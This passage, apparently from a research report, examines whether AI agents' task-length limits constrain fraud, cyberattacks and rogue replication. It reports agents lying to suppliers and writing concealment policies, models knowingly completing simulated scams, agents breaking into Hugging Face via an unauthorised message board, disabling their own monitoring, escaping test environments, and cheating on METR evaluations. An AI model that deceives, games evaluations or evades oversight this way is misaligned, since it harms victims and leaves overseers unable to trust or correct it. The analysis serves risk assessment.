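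The latest models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to that test, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the leading models of early 2025 became less active as their runs went on. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Running GPT-6 Sol for the simulated year costs about $104.

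Andon Labs observes that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Grok 4.7 also wrote a standing policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes. A written policy like this can keep a deception going after the agent no longer has access to the conversation that started it.

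A model can score low on a long task for reasons other than its length. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November, according to the 新智元 article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was taking a test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Excessive suspicion hurt its score, which is a different problem from losing track of the work.

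In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent ran 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol, which averaged about 309,000 yuan, beat a simple program with fixed stocking rules, which reached 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start in 13 of the 15 runs, although changing conditions in the simulation may explain some of the slowdown.

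In one breakdown, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to ship more units of a product than the warehouse held, then corrected itself. Five days later it made the same four requests and the same correction. This bears directly on fraud because, in a conversation, such an agent would apologise for a contradiction and then repeat it to someone who remembers the apology.

The simulations also omit some of the difficulties of long-running fraud. Backlund and Petersson's runs took five to ten hours of real time, so the agents never had to resume after a gap of days. No customer compared what the agent wrote in March with what it wrote in January. Simulated customers are also easier to find than real ones. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AIs start real businesses with their own ideas. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had together made 12 sales and lost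 about $2,700, and none was in profit. A fraudster also has to find strangers who will pay.

### Frauds that take minutes

Many frauds don't require a long relationship. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a dishonest seller who asks for an advance payment on a marketplace site. Each model held 120 conversations of at most 12 turns, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost at most $18 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

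That 61% does not estimate how many real people would pay, because Squire instructed every simulated buyer to want the item and accept a fee, and because a trusting model is easily defrauded when it plays both seller and buyer. The differences between buyers are more informative. Three kinds of buyer, including one who disliked paying in advance, paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud. The fourth kind, who insisted on some evidence of who the seller was, paid in only 21%.

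The models also differed in willingness. Kimi K3 took payment in 99 of its 120 conversations and Claude Opus 5.5 in 25, while Grok 4.7 refused every time. Across all the models, the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway in 133 conversations. A fraudster can choose the most willing model, so one model's refusals protect few people.

Phone fraud can be just as short. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in 2024 on an experiment in which voice agents completed 36% of common phone scams. The bank-transfer scam took 26 actions, and complex scams lasted up to three minutes. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024) tested automated calls on 240 participants. The calls persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti,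 Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 voice recordings, half of them AI-generated, and often could not tell which were which.

According to a summary on AI Directory, a website that catalogues AI products, a working paper compared AI and human callers on overdue consumer loans. The AI could explain the debt and answer questions, but it was substantially worse at persuading borrowers to pay, and it may also have harmed later repayment. Debt collection is an imperfect comparison with fraud, because an honest caller can't invent a story and the borrower already knows about the debt. Still, the calls involved real money, unlike the requests in the romance-baiting trial and in Squire's simulations, and here the human callers did better.

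### What limits a sustained fraud

Under the two-way test, lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle to sustained fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of fraud operations and found that recruits without experience learn the work from written playbooks. A 2025 model could also keep up a conversation for a week.

AISI's researchers tested models' knowledge of fraud in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They put 12 successive requests, two for each of six stages of a fraud, to 14 models. Of the responses, 88.5% were refusals or generic information, and 67.5% were refusals or no better than a basic web search. These scores depend on both a model's knowledge and how readily it refuses. Among models whose makers had removed the safeguards, 22.5% of responses contained material that a criminal could use immediately,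 compared with 5.6% overall. The requests were fixed in advance and no victim took part, so the test measures advice to a fraudster, not the ability to carry out a fraud.

The limit changes from one part of a sustained fraud to the next.

| Part of the fraud | What probably holds an AI back | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Accounts, platform detection, strangers' lack of interest | Few sales in Andon Labs' real businesses |
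| Conversation for a week | Very little | Gressel and colleagues' trial |
| Conversation for months | Possibly length | Simulated shops only |
| Persuading someone to pay a large sum | Possibly skill | Debt-collection calls |
| Receiving and laundering the money | Access and accomplices | Gressel and colleagues' interviews |

Only one row clearly points to task length, and nobody has measured it directly. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists always take over for the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Kremer's model predicts this arrangement, with the best workers at the end of the chain. An agent with a longer time horizon could take over more of the conversation, but the other limits would remain. Sustained fraud is therefore a weak example of a hazard limited by task length alone.

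Detecting a long fraud differs from detecting an intrusion. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran every message through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged at most 18.8% of the conversations, and every flag was a mistake, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. One of the filters caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain obvious threats. Each message in a long fraud looks harmless, so the extra weeks don't give a filter that checks single messages more chances to catch it. They would help a defender who reads the whole conversation and looks for sudden intimacy followed by talk of money, as the researchers recommend.

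### Breadth against length

The total harm from fraud is roughly the number of people approached, times the share who pay, times the average loss. A limit on the length of tasks an AI can complete mainly holds down the average loss. Fraudsters run long frauds because building trust over time can get far more money from each victim, often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and can win over people who would refuse a stranger. An AI that can't sustain a relationship can still attempt many short frauds at once.

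If one real person in a thousand paid the $70 fee in Squire's scenario, taking as much money as a single $50,000 romance-baiting fraud would require about 714,000 conversations. At Squire's cost of about 1.5 cents each, the models would cost less than $11,000, so conversation would no longer be the main expense. But if the marketplace closed each account after an average of 100 conversations, the fraudster would need more than 7,000 accounts. Replacing one long fraud with many short ones avoids the difficulty of long tasks, while requiring the fraudster to get enough accounts and avoid detection. A platform that sees the same approach thousands of times has a better chance of recognising it than any single victim does.

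AI can also help a long fraud reach more victims without running all of it. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff handled first contact and daily conversation. If AI replaced them, about 39 people would remain, and the division could defraud more victims only if those people had time to take more victims through the final stage. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to replacing staff with AI, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models. That barrier weakens as models get cheaper, whether or not their time horizons grow.

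## Records of ordinary work and real attacks

Records of real use avoid a limitation of cyber ranges, laboratory trials and simulated shops, which all use tasks that researchers designed. AI companies have started to publish how often agents finish the work that employees give them, and investigators have described attacks in which AI carried out much of the attack itself. Nobody controls the conditions of real use, though, so it is harder to tell from these records why an agent failed or why a person stepped in.

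### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. It estimates how long each delegated task would take a person and how often agents finished without anyone intervening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated human time | Finished unassisted, March | Finished unassisted, October | Increase in the odds |
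|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, explains how it estimated success rates at that time. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably easier for agents, so the rates may be too high. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

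The two bands give a rough time horizon for real work if each is represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and a curve of the kind METR uses is drawn through both points. On those assumptions, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points determine such a curve exactly, so the data can't show how well it fits, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest band. Still, the estimates suggest that agents now succeed at long tasks much more often but have not become much more dependable on short ones. The improvement on long tasks mainly helps attackers who can tolerate failures.

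Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unassisted on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems but on 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models, an 11-fold difference in the odds of success. In October, the odds fell 1.6-fold from the shorter band of task lengths to the longer one, so the kind of work mattered as much as about five doublings of length. This comparison is loose, because the two kinds of work may also differ in length.

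Monitoring a training run can take weeks, but most checks do not depend on the previous one, so an early mistake does little damage later. Agents evidently manage work that lasts a long time if few of its steps depend on earlier ones. Code for running models, by contrast, has many parts that must fit together.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% result as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, since some of the remaining tasks presumably succeeded after a person helped. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so total successes were more than twice the number achieved without help. OpenAI counted these interventions but did not sort them by purpose. They could have supplied a missing fact, corrected the agent's course or settled a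 choice that the researcher had left open.

In interviews covered by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Many of the interventions were therefore probably decisions, which a longer time horizon alone would not remove.

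More agent work has not produced proportionally more research. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that token use rose about 900% from July while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled out. Experiments need computing power, which OpenAI names as a possible limit on progress. A criminal operation could face a similar limit if agents multiplied its messages or scans but not its accounts or accomplices.

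### Figures from other companies

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. This is consistent with OpenAI's uneven results, since the slower parts of a process limit its overall speed even when other parts get faster.

Anthropic uses a different measure. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. OpenAI counts only tasks completed without human help, so its 46% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

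METR examined Anthropic's progress in early November and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion, because a rival whose models are nearly as good should show a similar speed-up. But the two companies may organise their work differently, and faster progress need not mean more experiments per person.

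Public code is a record that no company selected for release. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the Codex repository and asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. The figure covers the combined work of people and agents, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

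### Naam's argument

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The essay compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with two kinds of forecast. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, into a METR-style time horizon. The other is the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

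| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| From the index, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From the index, for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| From the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these multiples gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The curve through OpenAI's two October bands gave 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI looks reasonable.

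Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rough estimates above support this at 80% success but much less strongly at 50%, where the estimated doubling time of five months is fairly close to the 3.6 months on METR's benchmark.

Naam suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark the results. METR recognises the same problem. It also pointed out in January 2026 that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. METR said that because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone.

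### How much of the gap the objections explain

Naam's addendum considers three objections: that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data the essay uses, and that some real tasks are impossible. The way companies collect the data raises two more objections, that researchers choose what to delegate and that real work has a stricter standard of success.

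The choice of index matters most for the largest multiples. METR's recent benchmark gives the best models a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If their 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of that, as METR found earlier, it is between 7 and 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure. Using METR's own results instead of the index therefore removes most of the 133-fold gap, but not the gap that Naam found for matched models. A lead by Anthropic could explain why the best models score higher than OpenAI's and Google's, but not why the same models do so much worse at real work than on benchmarks.

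The choice of tasks to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. If agents succeed on 80% of well-specified tasks and 20% of vague ones, and half of the delegated tasks are vague, the overall success rate is 50%. If researchers then trust the agents more and the vague share rises to 70%, the rate falls to 38% although the agents are as good as before. Researchers might instead learn not to delegate tasks that agents fail, which would raise the rate. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for part of the improvement since March, so the data cannot isolate the growth in ability.

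Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. Real assignments include some impossible tasks, such as bugs that nobody can reproduce and requests that rest on a mistake. If a share q of tasks is impossible, an agent must succeed on 0.8/(1 − q) of the others to reach 80% overall. The next table shows the size of this effect, using the slope of GPT-5's success curve on METR's tasks.

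| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon too short by a factor of | 80% horizon too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 19% | 1.8 | 38 |

If nearly a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, that alone could produce the gap that Naam found for matched models. But it would shorten the 50% horizon less than twofold, while OpenAI's October data imply an 18-fold difference, with a horizon of about 2.2 hours in real work compared with 40 hours on the benchmark. Impossible tasks can therefore explain only part of the difference. It is also better to compare benchmarks with real work at 50% success, because impossible tasks affect the result far less there.

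The standard of success probably matters more. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real issues in software projects and found that 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the proposed changes and found none good enough for a project to accept without further work. With so few reviewed, the true share of acceptable changes could still have been as high as 18%. The model often wrote the core of a solution correctly, so it fell short partly because it lacked the care and context that colleagues expect.

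Errors in the time estimates could account for some of the rest. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times would move its horizons about 2.3-fold. If that error and a 10% share of impossible tasks both worked in Naam's favour, they would reduce the 33-fold gap to about sixfold. The internal estimates also have errors. A researcher who knows the code needs less time than the newcomers METR pays, so an internal "three-hour task" may be harder than a three-hour task on the benchmark.

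The multiples also exaggerate the difference in ability. Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. If that holds for office work, going from 12-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks takes almost no extra ability, and the part of the gap that reflects a difference in ability is closer to 13-fold.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the internal horizon grows as fast as the benchmark horizon has recently, closing the gap would take about 18 months, which is a large correction to forecasts of when agents can replace staff. The correction is probably smaller for attacks, because an intruder does not need a maintainer's approval and an intrusion either reaches the data or fails. It may be larger for a sustained fraud, where the victim's judgement decides the outcome and no program can check progress.

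### An espionage campaign with people at the checkpoints

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days while it closed accounts and notified victims.

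Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, mainly to approve moving to the next phase and to decide what to take. If each target counted as a campaign, thirty targets would have required only 120 to 180 such decisions. The attackers' scaffold also saved the state of the work between sessions, so no single run of the model had to last for the whole operation.

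People also had to check the results, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained access that did not work or secrets that were public. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In terms of the chain model, the checkpoints stopped errors from passing into the next phase. Suppose a campaign has five phases, each with a 60% chance of success. Without checks, it succeeds 8% of the time. If someone notices each failed phase and has the agent repeat it once, the chance rises to 42%.

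At the time, the best models succeeded about half the time on METR software tasks that take an expert roughly two to four hours. A campaign against a well-run organisation would take an expert much longer, so the operation fits the idea that people can overcome a model's limit on task length by dividing the work and checking the pieces. The operators seem to have supplied less knowledge, although they needed some to build the scaffold.

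The 80% to 90% figure is easy to misread because much depends on what counts as work. A person who makes five decisions while an agent sends thousands of requests performs a tiny share of the actions but may supply most of the judgement. Goodin (2025), in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, reported doubts from outside security specialists. Anthropic also published no technical traces that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers.

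### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

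According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI's September report says that on 20 July, after discovering the compromise, the company shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

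During the attack, no one supplied knowledge, corrected the agents' course or made decisions for them. People had chosen the original task but not the target, and they intervened only to stop the agents. The break-in is therefore much stronger evidence of autonomous ability than the espionage campaign. It was also an accident in a research setting, where the agents had far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

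The message board may have mattered as much as any single agent's time horizon. An agent that ran out of budget or lost its way could leave useful results there for the next one. The number of agents also helped, since many attempts can succeed where a single one almost certainly fails. Sharing notes can lead agents to repeat each other's mistakes, but it also lets them start from the best result so far. A test that gives one agent one attempt would not measure either advantage.

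Not every incident inside OpenAI involved an attack. EconoTimes mentions a 20 October report on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) explains that the agents took routine instructions as permission. A person directed the work, but the agents misjudged how far the instructions went, and greater persistence would make this failure of judgement worse.

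### Criminal operations

The best public record of an AI-assisted crime in 2026 describes a broad but shallow break-in campaign. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. Amazon judged that the attacker was an individual or a small group with limited skills, who used several commercial AI services to plan the work and write tools.

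The attacker moved deeper into some victims' networks, apparently to prepare for extortion, but usually gave up on better-defended targets and tried easier ones. AI had supplied enough knowledge for routine cases, and the attacker, who knew little more than the AI, could not supply the rest. The campaign lasted more than five weeks, but it consisted of many short tasks, so its duration is poor evidence of a long time horizon.

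Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which AI had more freedom. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms, some of more than $500,000. The criminal let Claude make some tactical and strategic choices, such as what data to take, so even in 2025 people did not always make such decisions themselves.

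The same report describes a months-long fraud in which North Korean workers used Claude to get remote jobs at large American companies under false identities, and then to do the technical work. Many could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The workers kept the deception going themselves, from the application through to the daily tasks, while the AI helped with short pieces of skilled work. This is almost the reverse of an activity limited by task length, because the workers already had the persistence and lacked the knowledge.

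| Case | Who supplied the knowledge | Who kept the work on course | Who took the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Mostly AI, with a scaffold that people built | AI within phases, people between them | People |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | AI | AI, helped by a shared message board | AI |
| Firewall campaign, 2026 | Mostly AI | A person or small group | A person or small group |
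| Remote-job fraud, 2025 | AI | People | People |

The case in which AI did everything is the only one from the middle of 2026 and the only one in which nobody wanted an attack. AI's larger role in that case could reflect better models, but the criminals in the other cases may also have had reasons to stay involved. Someone who steals data for a government or for ransom has to choose what is valuable and avoid attracting attention, and people may keep making those decisions even when an agent could.

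### Cases missing from the record

A real incident proves that an operation is possible, but it cannot show how often similar attempts fail. Most published cases start from a success that somebody noticed. Anthropic's account includes thirty targets and a handful of successes, so readers can roughly estimate a success rate.

Long attacks are also overrepresented in the record because defenders have more time to detect them. At the 5% hourly chance of detection used earlier, defenders would catch 23% of five-hour attacks and 87% of forty-hour ones. If both were equally common, long attacks would make up nearly four fifths of detected cases. Real AI-assisted attacks may therefore be shorter, on average, than the ones investigators describe.

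AI companies can detect only the misuse of their own services. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with the developer. AISI found in July 2026 that one open-weight model was only about four months behind the most cyber-capable models on its tests. Fraud victims often do not report their losses, and they may never learn that an AI wrote the messages.

The companies also decide what to disclose. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments. The two counts may use different definitions, and the state has yet to prove its case. A company may keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, or publicise one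 that makes its model look powerful. For this reason, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in carries more weight than OpenAI's own account, although it was possible only because OpenAI had kept records of what the agents did.

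## Threat models and safety thresholds that use task length

Nobody has used AI to cause a pandemic, and no AI has copied itself beyond anyone's control, so analysts cannot learn from records of real use what would limit such harms. Instead, they build threat models, which describe the stages by which a harm could occur, and ask experts which stages would be hardest. Experts can judge activities that nobody can safely test, but their answers are only opinions, and much of their experience comes from attacks that people carried out without AI.

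### What past attacks would cost to repeat

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They picked seven common types of attack and divided each into the seven stages of a standard attack model, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal.

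To find the hardest stages, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 or later. Each expert took two attacks. For every stage, the expert estimated how many days of work a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. A second expert then either made a separate estimate or commented on the first. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least a tenth of the total cost. The last column below converts the money back into days, assuming 250 working days a year.

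| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost | Average cost | Days for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tools for the attack | 9 | 36% | $206,700 | 103 |
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Achieving the goal | 5 | 11% | $16,500 | 8 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% | $15,800 | 8 |
| Remote control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 | 9 |
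| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 | 4 |

The row for achieving the goal leaves out the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which alone would raise that stage's average cost to $525,000. The sample has only 13 attacks, chosen because they did so much damage, so one unusual case can change the ranking.

The experts imagined a skilled specialist doing the work, so the survey measures how much work each stage takes, not whether a beginner could do it. It is therefore closer to a measure of task length than of the knowledge required. But a hundred days of work is not always one long task, because several people can share some work, such as a search for weaknesses.

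The shares also limit how much AI could save at any one stage. If AI made building the tools free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much. If it made information-gathering free as well, the attack would cost 45% as much. An AI that cut the work at every stage to 10% would cut the total cost to 10%, so a broad improvement at long tasks could matter more than excelling at the hardest stage.

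The same team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, then a recent model, 50 unpublished challenges based on the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. A limit of 30 commands per challenge left little room for long work. The model solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but 6% of those about exploiting weaknesses. The researchers suggest that avoiding detection may depend less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. The model often made small mistakes in multi-step tasks, which is consistent with a limit on task length, but it also showed a lack of skill by falling back on generic strategies or repeating minor variations of the same idea.

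### From benchmark scores to expected harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) numerically estimates the risk of a set of attack scenarios without AI. It then uses a model's scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how AI changes the factors that make up the risk. The estimates come from a Delphi process, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. Language models also simulate experts, which makes the process easier to repeat. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, combines the estimates, and repeated random sampling gives a range for the increase in expected harm.

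The results include a comparison of which attack stages gain most from AI, but the stage that gains most need not be the one that limits the attack. Suppose an attack's two stages have success rates of 5% and 50%, and AI raises them to 10% and 100%. Both rates double, but the first stage is still the obstacle, and further progress on the second would add nothing.

Benchmark scores are also a weak basis for judging long attacks. Cybench consists of separate competition tasks, and AISI found that models with equal scores on separate puzzles could differ greatly on a 32-step attack. The experts in the Delphi process therefore have to judge for themselves how performance on short tasks carries over to long ones. If the ability to sustain an attack improves faster than puzzle scores do, a risk model calibrated on those scores will show the increased risk too late.

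### A short horizon as evidence of safety

METR bases safety arguments on task length in its reports on individual models. These arguments concern the risk that an AI automates AI research, sabotages its developer's work, or copies itself and keeps running without human control, which METR calls rogue replication. Doing any of these on a dangerous scale would require long stretches of connected work, so an agent that fails at most tasks of a few hours is unlikely to manage it.

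In November 2025, for example, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5 for AI research and rogue replication. It also checked that OpenAI had not changed the model's design, training incentives or means of acting in ways critical to the risk, because such a change could have made the trend a poor guide. For GPT-5, METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

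The argument holds only for a limited time. Suppose, for illustration, that one of these threats requires a horizon of a working week, or 40 hours. That was 2.8 doublings above the top of the margin of error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 3.9 above the central estimate. At version 1.1's doubling time of 4.3 months, the best agents would have needed 12 to 17 months to reach it. OpenAI announced Astra ten months later. In METR's update, its horizon is about a working week.

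The measurements became less useful at the same time, partly because the task suite was close to saturation and partly because of cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A time horizon that changes with the scoring of such runs cannot support a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and the cheating is itself a reason for concern.

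METR has since relied more on reviewing the developers' own arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage case for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models was little help in judging the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and calibrated answers were hard to get. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

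By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

Completing tasks of a given length does not prove that a model is dangerous. METR's tasks are clearer than real work, and agents do worse on real work inside companies. A short horizon is strong evidence that an AI can't complete a long task. Once the horizon is long, the developer loses that evidence and has to show instead that people would notice the AI's misbehaviour or that the AI would not attempt it. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) found that models with longer horizons are better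 at monitoring other models and also better at evading monitors, which complicates the developer's case.

### Thresholds based on pace

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines a threshold for automated research by the rate of progress, not by task length. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment of the company or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

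A threshold based on the pace of research measures what matters more directly than one based on task length, because finishing long tasks speeds up research only if nothing else holds it back. Cotra calculates how much more productive researchers' labour must become to double the pace of progress. Progress is the product of better methods and more computing power for training, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, although METR had criticised an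 earlier staff survey as weak evidence.

The drawback is that only the company can measure its pace directly, and it notices a change only after the change has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) required deep access, and even then researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. By contrast, outsiders can measure task length on any public model.

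OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category comes closer to using length, but the necessary length depends on the harm. The company defines its cybersecurity and biology thresholds by what a model can accomplish. An outcome threshold is easier to justify than a number of hours, since the same number of hours can mean very different things in fraud and in intrusion. But a developer can't easily tell how close a model is to an outcome it has not yet achieved, and a time horizon gives some warning.

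In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than all its human researchers, during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. Because their revision depends on METR's reading of one company, it does not independently confirm that the pace has increased.

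### Forecasting when a length becomes feasible

The formula used earlier for the interval between two activities also gives a date for a single threat. If the threat requires work that takes an expert T hours, and the best agents have a horizon of h hours that doubles every d months, they will reach the necessary length after

months = d × log₂(T/h)

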